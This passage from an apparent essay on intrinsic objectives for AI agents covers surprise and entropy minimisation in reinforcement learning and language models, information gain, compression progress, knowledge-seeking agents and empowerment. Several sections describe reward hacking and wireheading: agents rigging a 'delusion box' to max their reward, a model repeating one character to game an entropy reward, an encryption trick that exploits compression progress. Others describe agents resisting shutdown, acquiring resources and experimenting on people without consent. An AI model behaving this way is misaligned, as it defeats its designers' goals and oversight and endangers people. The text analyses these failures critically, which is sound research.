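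An unstable environment wasn't enough by itself either. According to an appendix to the paper, Doom agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible because this returned them to a similar starting state, so the experimenters had to make them invulnerable during training. Tetris agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower, which also has low entropy, so the experimenters made a lost game clear the board without ending the episode or erasing its record of past states. The good play therefore came from the reward together with a rule that blocked an easier way to be predictable. The robot results depended less on such rules. With fixed-length episodes, the robot still fell less often from the cliff and the pedestal, although a treadmill task became harder to learn.

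Seeking and avoiding surprise can also work together. On the treadmill, SMiRL alone did not produce a good walking gait, but rewarding both predictability and novelty kept the robot on for longer. The two rewards don't simply cancel out, because the novelty reward compares a state with everything the agent has seen, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode. An agent could in principle switch between them, seeking surprise where random actions change little and avoiding it where the environment is already chaotic. This could help it learn skills in both kinds of environment, but would not determine which skills are worth having.

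Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding a kind of observation in s strongly affects what the agent does, so a designer can influence its behavior through the choice of s. In one Tetris experiment, they started the agent's history with images of a checkerboard pattern, and the agent reproduced the pattern. When a designer shapes p(s) in this way, it describes what the designer wants, and log p(s) is an ordinary reward.

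SMiRL seems more useful as a small addition to an existing reward. It sped up learning in tasks such as walking, where most surprises are accidents. In 2021, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* added it, with a weight of 0.12, to the usual energy reward in a simulated energy task, and energy use became steadier.

### Language models trained on their own confidence

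A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy minimisation trains the model to concentrate these probabilities on fewer tokens. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, use the loss (the quantity that training reduces)

L = (1/T) Σ Hₜ

Here T is the number of tokens in the model's answer and Hₜ is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities at step t. The loss does not use the correct answer. This is the main difference from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics and code, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

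*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to lower the entropy of a language model's outputs. The first minimised the entropy of the model's own answers directly, the second used negative entropy as the only reward in reinforcement learning, and the third sharpened the model's output probabilities as it wrote, without any training. On a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the reinforcement learning method did about as well on most mathematics and coding tasks as standard methods that used 60,000 labelled examples, and better on some. With the training-free method, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a test of scientific programming.

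Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also used negative entropy as a reward and reported gains for several model families on five benchmarks. On four of the five, however, the models were trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to new questions. On the fifth, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, most gains were small.

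Another variant, in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, groups answers by meaning and lowers the entropy over the groups, so two wordings of the same answer do not count as uncertainty. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

Gao and colleagues got their gains from a single question, about wind pressure on a sail, and ten training steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 53.0% to 78.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The absence of labels is less complete than it sounds, because they selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and this requires an answer key. (The listed answer to the sail problem is 12.8 miles per hour, although the correct value is about 12.7.) The gains also varied greatly from one starting model to another. These are average scores on four mathematics benchmarks, at the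 best point in training:

| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 44.1 | 39.1 |

The model with the largest gain had already been trained extensively on mathematics. SimpleRL-Zoo, which got worse, had already been through reinforcement learning. Even with the same model and settings, scores could differ by a factor of two depending on the random seed, so a single good run is weak evidence of improvement.

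### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a model is choosing between 408, the right answer to 17 × 24, and 398, a wrong one. If it gives the wrong answer a probability of 99%, its entropy is 0.08 bits. If it gives the right answer 60%, its entropy is 0.97 bits. The confident wrong answer therefore scores far better under entropy minimisation. A loss based on the surprisal of the correct answer would reverse the order, with 6.64 bits in the first case and 0.74 in the second. Entropy stays the same when the two answers swap probabilities, so it doesn't depend on which answer is right.

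Entropy minimisation can still raise test scores because training usually strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. For example, a model might face 100 mathematics questions with two possible answers each, and give the right answer a probability of 60% on 70 questions and 40% on the other 30. If it picks answers at random according to these probabilities, it gets 54 right on average. If training then raises the probability of each favoured answer from 60% to 99%, the average rises to almost 70, although the model has learned no new mathematics. If the model had favoured the right answer on only 40 questions, the same training would have lowered its average from 48 to about 40.

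In this example, the model could have got 70 right without any training by always giving its more likely answer. Real answers are more complicated because an early token affects all the later ones, but the example fits how Gao and colleagues interpret their results. They describe entropy minimisation as a way of shaping a model's probabilities, not as a way of learning.

Agarwal and colleagues say that entropy minimisation works only if a capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. They suggest that this requirement explains why Llama-3.1-8B gained less than Qwen on mathematics. They also tested Qwen-2.5 on reasoning about individual people's values, where it initially did poorly and entropy minimisation did not improve it. They conclude that the method is less suited to aligning a model with human values, because confidence there is not a reliable proxy for quality.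 This seriously limits the use of low entropy in place of a definition of what people want. Prabhudesai and colleagues also warn about models that are confident and wrong.

### What happens with longer training

Gao and colleagues found that mathematics scores peaked at about step 10 and then declined, while the loss kept falling. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this decline in more detail. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems with three rewards for confidence, two based on entropy and one on how far the model's probabilities were from uniform. They show that all three rewards lower the entropy of the model's outputs, though for two of them this relies on simplifying assumptions. Most of the base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, and some ended below where they started.

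The early gain was partly a matter of presentation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, to the MATH500 problems by whether they were correct and whether they were in the required format:

| Training step | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

By step 20, the model had gained 28 correct answers in the right format, but the total number of correct answers had fallen by two. It had learned to finish its answers properly. By step 40, it had lost 30 correct answers in total. (The paper's text says 235 correct answers remained, but its detailed counts give 261, and 235 is the number of wrong ones.)

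Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, tend to occur where the model's next-word prediction is uncertain, so penalising entropy makes them rarer. In one model their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. A model that rambles may benefit from fewer of these words, but with too few it may settle on its first idea. This explanation is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether restoring the words would restore accuracy. They suggest that Qwen2.5-Math kept improving during training because its stronger mathematical knowledge let it reason well with fewer of them.

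Models that already followed instructions gained little. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues mixed the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. The base model, with an initial entropy of 0.812, improved substantially, as did a mixture at 0.489. A mixture at 0.436 and the instruction-tuned model, at 0.377, barely improved. They conclude that initial entropy is a key factor. But mixing in the instruction-tuned model presumably also improves formatting, so the lower-entropy models may have gained little because they had few formatting errors left to fix, rather than because they had little entropy left to remove.

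The loss doesn't require the low-entropy text to be an answer. Summing entropy over all the tokens favors short answers, while averaging it, as Gao and colleagues do, lets a model improve its score by padding an answer with predictable text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), which proposes a rival measure of confidence, reports that an entropy reward led one model to repeat a single character regardless of the prompt. That text is almost perfectly predictable, so it earns close to the maximum reward.

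### Entropy collapse

Entropy also falls when models train on correct answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes entropy collapse, in which a model's entropy drops to a very low level during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and most of the probability goes to a few tokens. Zhang and colleagues quote a formula that Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted to such training runs:

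R = −a eᴴ + b

where R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are constants. With a = 10 and b = 70, for instance, performance is 43 when H = 1 and 59 when H = 0.1, and it can never exceed 60, because entropy can't fall below zero. On this account the model trades entropy for performance until it has almost none left.

The formula describes training in which a checker rewards correct answers. Entropy falls as performance improves in that setting because probability moves towards answers that passed the check, so the formula doesn't show that lowering entropy directly would help. The decline in the *No Free Lunch* experiments shows that the relationship can fail without a checker, an example of causal Goodhart.

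A result that Zhang and colleagues use helps explain the difference. For a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each choice, one training step changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

where η is the size of the step, p is the probability of a choice, and A is its advantage, meaning how much better than average its reward is. If the choices the model already favours earn the most reward, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If an unlikely choice turns out to be correct, the covariance can be negative and entropy can rise. But when the reward is log p itself, the covariance becomes the variance of log p, which is never negative. To this approximation, training on confidence can only narrow the model's choices, whereas a checker can sometimes widen them.

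Collapse has drawbacks even when the answers are improving. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that it can severely limit the variety of a model's outputs, which is a particular problem in reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that training with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but doesn't increase the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. *Revisiting Entropy* also found that more severe collapse was associated with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether it was right. Entropy minimisation depends on that indicator, so worse calibration may be one reason SimpleRL-Zoo got worse in the one-shot experiment.

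Many researchers who train reasoning models therefore try to keep entropy from falling too far. Some raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common in the model's output. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that this delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. According to the 2026 survey, Cui and colleagues found that adding a fixed entropy term to the loss is also insufficient. *UloRL* (2025) reports more success with excluding tokens from training if they appear in correct answers and the model already gives them a high probability. Entropy then rose during training in all three models tested.

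## Learning as a goal: information gain and compression

Information gain is the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about how the world works. An objective based on it would reward an agent for becoming surer because of evidence, whereas a language model trained on its own confidence becomes surer of its answers without seeing any new evidence. To lower the entropy of its beliefs, the agent usually has to seek out things it can't yet predict, which a surprise-minimising agent avoids.

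### Surprise and learning

Suppose an agent can flip either of two coins. It knows the first is fair. Each flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, but the agent learns nothing from it because its belief about the coin doesn't change. The second coin favours either heads or tails, landing on that side 90% of the time, and the agent considers the two biases equally likely. The first flip of this coin also has a surprisal of 1 bit, but if it lands heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 90%. The agent's uncertainty about the coin falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits and the other 0.47 bits of surprisal are noise.

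*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, instead use the KL divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. The two definitions agree on average but not for every observation. If the second flip lands tails, the agent is back at 50% and its uncertainty has risen by 0.53 bits, so its gain is −0.53 bits under the first definition, although it has clearly learned something. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits. Before the second flip, the expected gain is 0.21 bits under either definition.

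The gains get smaller because the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, and its total expected gain can't exceed that. Total surprisal has no such limit, because each flip still has an average surprisal of 0.47 bits even when the agent is sure which way the coin leans.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for surprisal can therefore get stuck watching something random, such as a television that shows static or jumps between channels. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It dates from the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors directly as rewards.

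In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested such rewards in 54 environments, mostly Atari games. Their agent learned to predict the next observation from the current one and its chosen action, and its reward was the surprisal of the observation that followed. In practice, they measured the prediction error in a compressed set of features of the screen, because predicting raw pixels worked badly. The agent received neither the game score nor a signal that a game had ended.

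It still learned to play many of the games. With features designed to capture what the agent can control, it scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games and got through more than 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. It also learned to avoid dying, since death returned it to the start of the game, which it already knew well. In Breakout, knocking out bricks produces increasingly complicated patterns, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, which would explain why seeking novelty so often raises the score. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

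Burda and colleagues ran the television experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. An agent trained on that reward alone never found it, while one with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. They explain that even a perfect model would not solve this problem, because the expected curiosity reward for a random event would then equal the event's entropy, and the agent would seek out the events with the most entropy.

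The earliest remedy, also from Schmidhuber, rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its error never falls. Later remedies try to remove the noise from the calculation. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains a representation in which neighbouring frames are as similar as possible, so random images should converge to an average that is easy to predict. Another method trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. On static, the predictions should all converge to the same average, which would remove the reward.

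*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how restricting the features to things the agent can affect was meant to avoid random distractions, but failed once the agent held the TV's remote control. Another option is to reward rarely visited states, but counting visits isn't feasible when there are too many different states. A designer must then decide which states are similar enough to count as the same, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the reward depends completely on that choice.

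A more basic difficulty is that an agent can't always distinguish noise from a pattern that is too hard for it to learn. The digits of pi follow an exact rule, but a small neural network can't tell them from random digits. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error would abandon them, which is sensible if it can't learn the rule but a mistake for a more capable agent that could.

Information gain and related measures also capture learning only after it has happened, while an agent has to decide in advance what to study. An ideal agent could calculate the expected gain of every plan, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider the shortest program that reproduces some data within a time limit. As the limit increases, the program can get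 shorter, and they treat each drop in length as a discovery. They prove, under certain assumptions about how the data arose, that the probability of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple computing systems supported this. An agent could reasonably use this result to decide when to give up.

### Compression progress

Shorter descriptions are also the basis of Schmidhuber's own theory of curiosity. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposed rewarding an agent for actions that help it compress its growing record of observations. The reward can be written as

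progress = L(before) − L(after)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the whole record, including the bits that describe the agent's model. If an agent has recorded 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a fair-coin model needs 1,000 bits. Once the agent discovers the bias, it needs about 469 bits, plus perhaps 20 to state what the bias is, so it earns about 511 bits of reward. It earns nothing for the same discovery again. A fair coin earns it nothing at any point, because no model can shorten the record.

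In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that the drive to find shorter descriptions of data motivates infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians. In his view, observers find data beautiful when they can describe it briefly, and interesting while their description is getting shorter. For example, Newton's law of gravity let physicists describe many observations briefly, and Einstein's general relativity shortened the description further by compactly explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

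He presented the theory at the Singularity Summit in 2009. A report in The New Atlantis (2009) recounts his example of a robot that would be bored in a dark room because the darkness is already fully compressed. The reporter doubted that the theory covered most of art, since people who enjoy a Jackson Pollock painting may be responding to its fractal patterns, but they admire the painting rather than an equation.

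Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a different objection from the audience. In *Unforeseen maximum*, he recalls that Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as the best and most moral utility function for an AI, expecting it to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could achieve much more compression progress by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

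Suppose the device encrypts a million ones using a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the AI can't compress the stream, so describing it takes a million bits. When the device reveals the key, the AI can describe the stream as "a million ones, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits if the AI already has a description of the encryption method. The AI therefore earns almost a million bits of reward, close to the most that any million bits of data could provide. It can repeat the process with a new key for as long as it has power. The device must choose the key itself, because an AI that knew the key in advance could compress the stream from the start.

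Neither Yudkowsky's article nor MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk in which he retold the story, records an answer from Schmidhuber. The objection would be hard to answer from the definition, since Schmidhuber's 2007 paper describes the drive as a search for unknown regularities that are quick to learn, and the encrypted stream contains such regularities. A designer could forbid encryption, but the AI might then have a machine generate difficult puzzles and supply the solutions. The rule about giving up on data that has stopped yielding progress doesn't help either. It might lead an ordinary observer to abandon the stream, but an AI that built the device knows that the key is coming.

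The objection is to making compression progress the whole purpose of a capable AI. It does not show that Schmidhuber is wrong about what makes people curious, and it does not apply to an agent that can only walk around a maze, because such an agent cannot build the device. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook such possibilities because they search for plans they would like, and nobody finds encrypted ones and zeros attractive.

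### Knowledge-seeking agents

Information gain fares better than compression progress in this example. An ideal reasoner that knows how the device works is uncertain only about the key, so it can gain at most 256 bits per round, however long the stream is. If it treats the key as a random draw, like a coin flip, it gains nothing. Laurent Orseau and others have studied idealised agents that reason this way and whose only goal is knowledge.

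In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world completely. Like Hutter's AIXI, it considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each one a prior probability. An observation rules out the programs that predicted something else, and the agent chooses actions it expects to rule out as much as possible.

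This works if the world is deterministic. In a random world, the agent has the noisy-TV problem. Some program predicts each possible sequence of coin flips, so every flip rules out more programs and the agent counts it as knowledge. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, dealt with this by letting the hypotheses include chance. Their agent maximises expected information gain, which for the next observation is

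Σ w(ν) D(ν‖ξ)

Here w(ν) is the agent's current probability for hypothesis ν, and ξ is its overall prediction, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by those probabilities. The gain is large when the predictions of plausible hypotheses differ from the average. For the coin of unknown bias, each hypothesis is 0.53 bits away from the 50/50 average, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits, as before. For the coin known to be fair, the only hypothesis is also the average, so the gain is zero.

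Orseau and colleagues show that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. Roughly, if two plausible hypotheses still disagreed about an action, the agent could gain information by trying it, but its uncertainty is limited, so it can't keep gaining large amounts forever. The agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it could learn nothing more.

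*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the 2011 and 2013 agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This means that their expected future score approaches that of the best possible policy for that environment. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it must balance learning against collecting reward and may stop exploring too soon.

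These results are about ideal agents, which would need unlimited computation to run in full. The amount of knowledge also depends on the hypotheses, as the coin flips show. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for demonstrating small versions of these agents, calls knowledge an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior", both of which the designer has to choose.

### The delusion box

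A knowledge-seeking agent also has less reason to tamper with its sensors. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a device between an agent and the world that can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the program that this "delusion box" runs. It could, for instance, show itself the pictures of diamonds from Everitt and colleagues' example without having to find any stickers. Ring and Orseau compare what four kinds of agent would do:

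- A reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to the maximum and leaves it there. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, it does this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- An agent with a goal stated in terms of observations programs the box to show that the goal has been reached.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations programs the box to produce an easy sequence. This is surprise minimisation taken to its limit.
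- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It wrote the program, so it knows what the box will show, and meanwhile it can't observe the world outside.

They call these conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is only that it will not use the box consistently. That agent is Orseau's earlier design, which counts noise as knowledge. It might well use a box that contained a source of true randomness, while the 2013 agent would not.

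The argument also assumes that the agent can work out everything its own program will do. No real agent can, so the protection is weaker for any agent that could be built. Such an agent could write a short program whose output looked random to it, then spend a long time discovering the pattern. An agent rewarded for compression progress could use the box to run Yudkowsky's encryption device, provided that the box could keep the key secret.

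Hibbard's alternative computes reward from the agent's beliefs, so those beliefs also need to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A mistaken belief like this is a more urgent problem than self-deception.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, because it keeps seeking information about the real world and behaves as its designers intended. They show that the agent would really learn, but not whether its designers should want it to learn by any available means.

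### People as experiments

The calculation for the coin of unknown bias also applies to a medical trial. Suppose a drug kills either 10% or 90% of the people who take it, and an agent considers the two equally likely. The agent gains an expected 0.53 bits by giving the drug to one person and 0.21 bits by giving it to a second. If a test on cultured cells would provide 0.4 bits and the agent can run only one experiment, it will give the drug to a person. It ends up with a true belief about the drug, without deceiving itself or watching noise.

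Information gain has no term for harm or consent, so the formula does not penalise this choice. It also has no term for importance. Answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely gives at most 1 bit, even if the question is whether a vaccine works. Finding the heaviest of a million grains of sand can give about 20 bits. An agent that maximised information gain would have a reason to weigh the sand before it finished testing the vaccine, unless the vaccine led to more knowledge later.

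Such an agent might keep some people alive because they are among the most complicated things it could study, but this gives people little protection. It might still harm individuals in experiments, which often reveal more than observation, just as a biologist may preserve a species and still dissect individual animals. Its interest would also decline as people became easier to predict, and it might learn more by using the land and energy that people use for telescopes or computers instead.

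People who tried to stop the experiments could also become an obstacle to the agent. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky argues that agents with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Ring and Orseau find a version of this in their knowledge-seeking agent. When they let the environment alter or delete its code, the agent tries to survive so that it can keep learning, although survival does not become its only aim. Being switched off resembles the inescapable traps that the 2013 agent avoids.

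Designers could give some questions more weight and subtract a penalty for harm. Some researchers already use a language model to identify interesting tasks, on the grounds that it has learned human ideas of what is worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, but doubt that the same things are worth learning for people and machines. The human judgement is what makes this approach useful for safety, but relying on it means giving up the hope of stating a goal without first stating what people value. Judging which tasks are interesting also doesn't settle which experiments are acceptable.

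Information gain is easier to defend as a small part of an objective than as the whole. In five Atari games where points are rare, Burda and colleagues gave their curiosity reward a weight of 0.01 and added it to the game score, and the agent did better in four. Expected free energy also combines an information-gain term with a term for preferred observations. In both cases, the designer has to supply the rest of the objective.

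## Empowerment: definition and worked cases

An agent that maximises empowerment tries to reach a position where its actions could make a large difference to what it observes afterwards, whereas one that maximises information gain tries to find out how the world works. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed empowerment as a goal that would suit any animal or robot, whatever its body or surroundings. They noticed that people want money and chimpanzees want status, both of which bring more options later. Similarly, a player of the board game Othello is usually better placed with more available moves. Their rule for an agent with no particular goal is to keep its options open, other things being equal.

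### The definition

An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions to its sensors:

E = max I(Aⁿ; S)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, S is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw the sequence. Empowerment is zero if nothing the agent does affects that reading.

The formula uses a sequence of actions because a single action often achieves little. The number of actions, n, is the horizon, and effects that appear after the last action don't count. The agent must choose the whole sequence in advance, which makes the calculation easier but ignores skills that depend on feedback, such as catching a ball. Later versions of the definition let the agent react to what it observes.

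The sensors determine which outcomes count as different. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. If the sensors record only which page is open, the two actions have the same outcome, but if they also record hand movements, the outcomes differ. Using the agent's own sensors avoids the need for an outside observer. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but that ability doesn't add to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any result.

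Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways the agent could act, it doesn't depend on how the agent actually behaves. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment does depend on what the agent knows about its starting state. Suppose a button toggles a lamp. If the agent knows that the lamp is on, it can choose the final state, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off and the agent can't tell which, pressing the button doesn't change those odds, so the agent has zero empowerment.

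### Calculating empowerment

Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can stay where it is or move one tile left, right or forward, and its sensors measure its position. With a horizon of one action, it has four distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If there is a wall on its left, trying to move left has the same result as staying still, so three outcomes remain and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

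Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. A two-way switch that always works gives 1 bit. If the light does the opposite of the switch's setting 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where 0.47 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Empowerment reaches zero at a failure rate of 50% and returns to 1 bit at 100%, because a switch that always does the opposite offers as much control as one that always works.

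For harder cases, researchers often use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which gradually improves the probabilities of the action sequences. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the steps, which in bits are roughly these:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate the KL divergence of its outcomes from the average outcomes of all the sequences, weighted by their current probabilities. The divergence is large if the sequence leads somewhere unusual.
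3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average divergence, which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

For the robot beside the wall, each action starts with a probability of 1/4. Staying still and moving left each have a divergence of 1 bit, and the other two actions each have 2 bits, so the first estimate is 1.5 bits. The update changes the probabilities to 1/6 for each of the first two actions and 1/3 for each of the other two. The three outcomes are now equally likely, and the estimate is 1.58 bits, the correct value. With noisy actions, the algorithm usually needs more rounds.

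The maximisation matters most when many actions have the same effect. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If it chose at random, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, but its empowerment is 1 bit because it can reliably choose between two states. In another of their examples, an agent can fall into a trap it can't escape. When the horizon is long, most random action sequences end in the trap, so the mutual information under random choice is close to zero, while empowerment still takes into account the sequence that avoids it.

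The computation required grows quickly with the horizon. Five actions give 125 sequences over a horizon of 3 and almost 10 million over a horizon of 10, and the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. Larger systems therefore need approximations, such as variational estimates computed with neural networks.

### Grid worlds and balancing tasks

Klyubin and colleagues began with an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay still. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five, wherever it is. When they added a box that the agent couldn't move, the box blocked its path and five-step empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. When the agent could push the box, five-step empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose among combinations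 of its own position and the box's.

They also tested a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of 10 steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits (about 23 reachable cells) in the most isolated cells to 6.41 bits (about 85) in the best connected. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, which is why central positions score well. Jung and colleagues compare these positions to the middle of a football goal, where a goalkeeper stands before a penalty because the ball could go either way.

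Balancing tasks gave more striking results. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues applied empowerment to a pole hinged to a moving cart, without specifying that the pole should stay upright. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* later cited pole balancing as a demonstration that empowerment is a viable objective. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one movement. At each step, their program chose the action that led to the state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pendulum back and forth, raised it and kept it balanced, in nearly the same way as a controller designed for that goal. The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions.

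A pendulum near the top can fall either way after a small push, so a short sequence of actions can lead to very different results. When it hangs down, gravity keeps pulling it back, so the results are more alike. The bicycle also has to avoid falling, because once it has fallen, no action has any effect and its empowerment is zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death the same way, which would give an agent a reason to avoid predators.

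These tasks suit empowerment unusually well because in each one the designer wants to keep the system from falling into a state where it can do little. Jung and colleagues point out that the method would fail if someone wanted the pendulum to stay at an oblique angle. They consider such a goal unnatural unless someone specifies it, but people often have specific goals like this.

The experiments also needed more design than the formula suggests. Without noise, almost every sequence of motor commands would leave the pendulum in a slightly different position, and nearly every state would score the maximum of log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits. Jung and colleagues therefore added noise so that similar positions would count as the same. They set the amount of noise, the horizon and the length of a time step by trial and error for each task. In a third task, a simulated gymnast swung up into a handstand and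 held it, but one of its three actions was a controller they had designed for balancing in that position. The gymnast still had to choose the right moment to use this controller based on empowerment, but the goal was already partly built into its actions.

In a further test, the program had to learn how the pendulum moved. It settled into balancing after 3 episodes. A standard method with an explicit goal needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, but performed better in the end. The two methods used different models of the pendulum, which probably accounts for some of the gap in learning speed.

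### Effective empowerment, reachable states and success

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and later states under the behaviour the agent actually follows, without the maximisation. If a person has a reliable light switch and turns the light on 90% of the time, the switch gives 1 bit of empowerment but only 0.47 bits of effective empowerment. If the person always leaves the light on, effective empowerment is zero, although the switch still works.

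*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment to train assistants, partly because one can estimate it from records of what people do, without working out what they could have done. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the fact that effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions. Someone who has firm habits or has made up their mind acts more predictably, so they can have a low score without having lost any freedom.

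When actions are reliable and the sensors report everything, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. If an agent's only action is to press a button that sends it to one of 1,000 rooms at random, it can reach 1,000 states, but its empowerment is zero because it can't influence which one.

The state with the most empowerment is also not always the goal, and keeping options open usually means giving up some reward, as Catenacci Volpi and Polani note in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*. They instead maximise empowerment only over behaviour that is expected to achieve a chosen minimum reward. They argue that giving up reward can be worthwhile when goals change often and unexpectedly. But someone has to supply the reward function, so this version no longer avoids the problem of stating a goal.

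The definition of empowerment doesn't include happiness. A person who spends their savings on a house they love may end up happier but with fewer options. Other measures, such as Alex Turner and colleagues' POWER, start from many possible goals instead of counting outcomes.

### Twenty lamps and a lever

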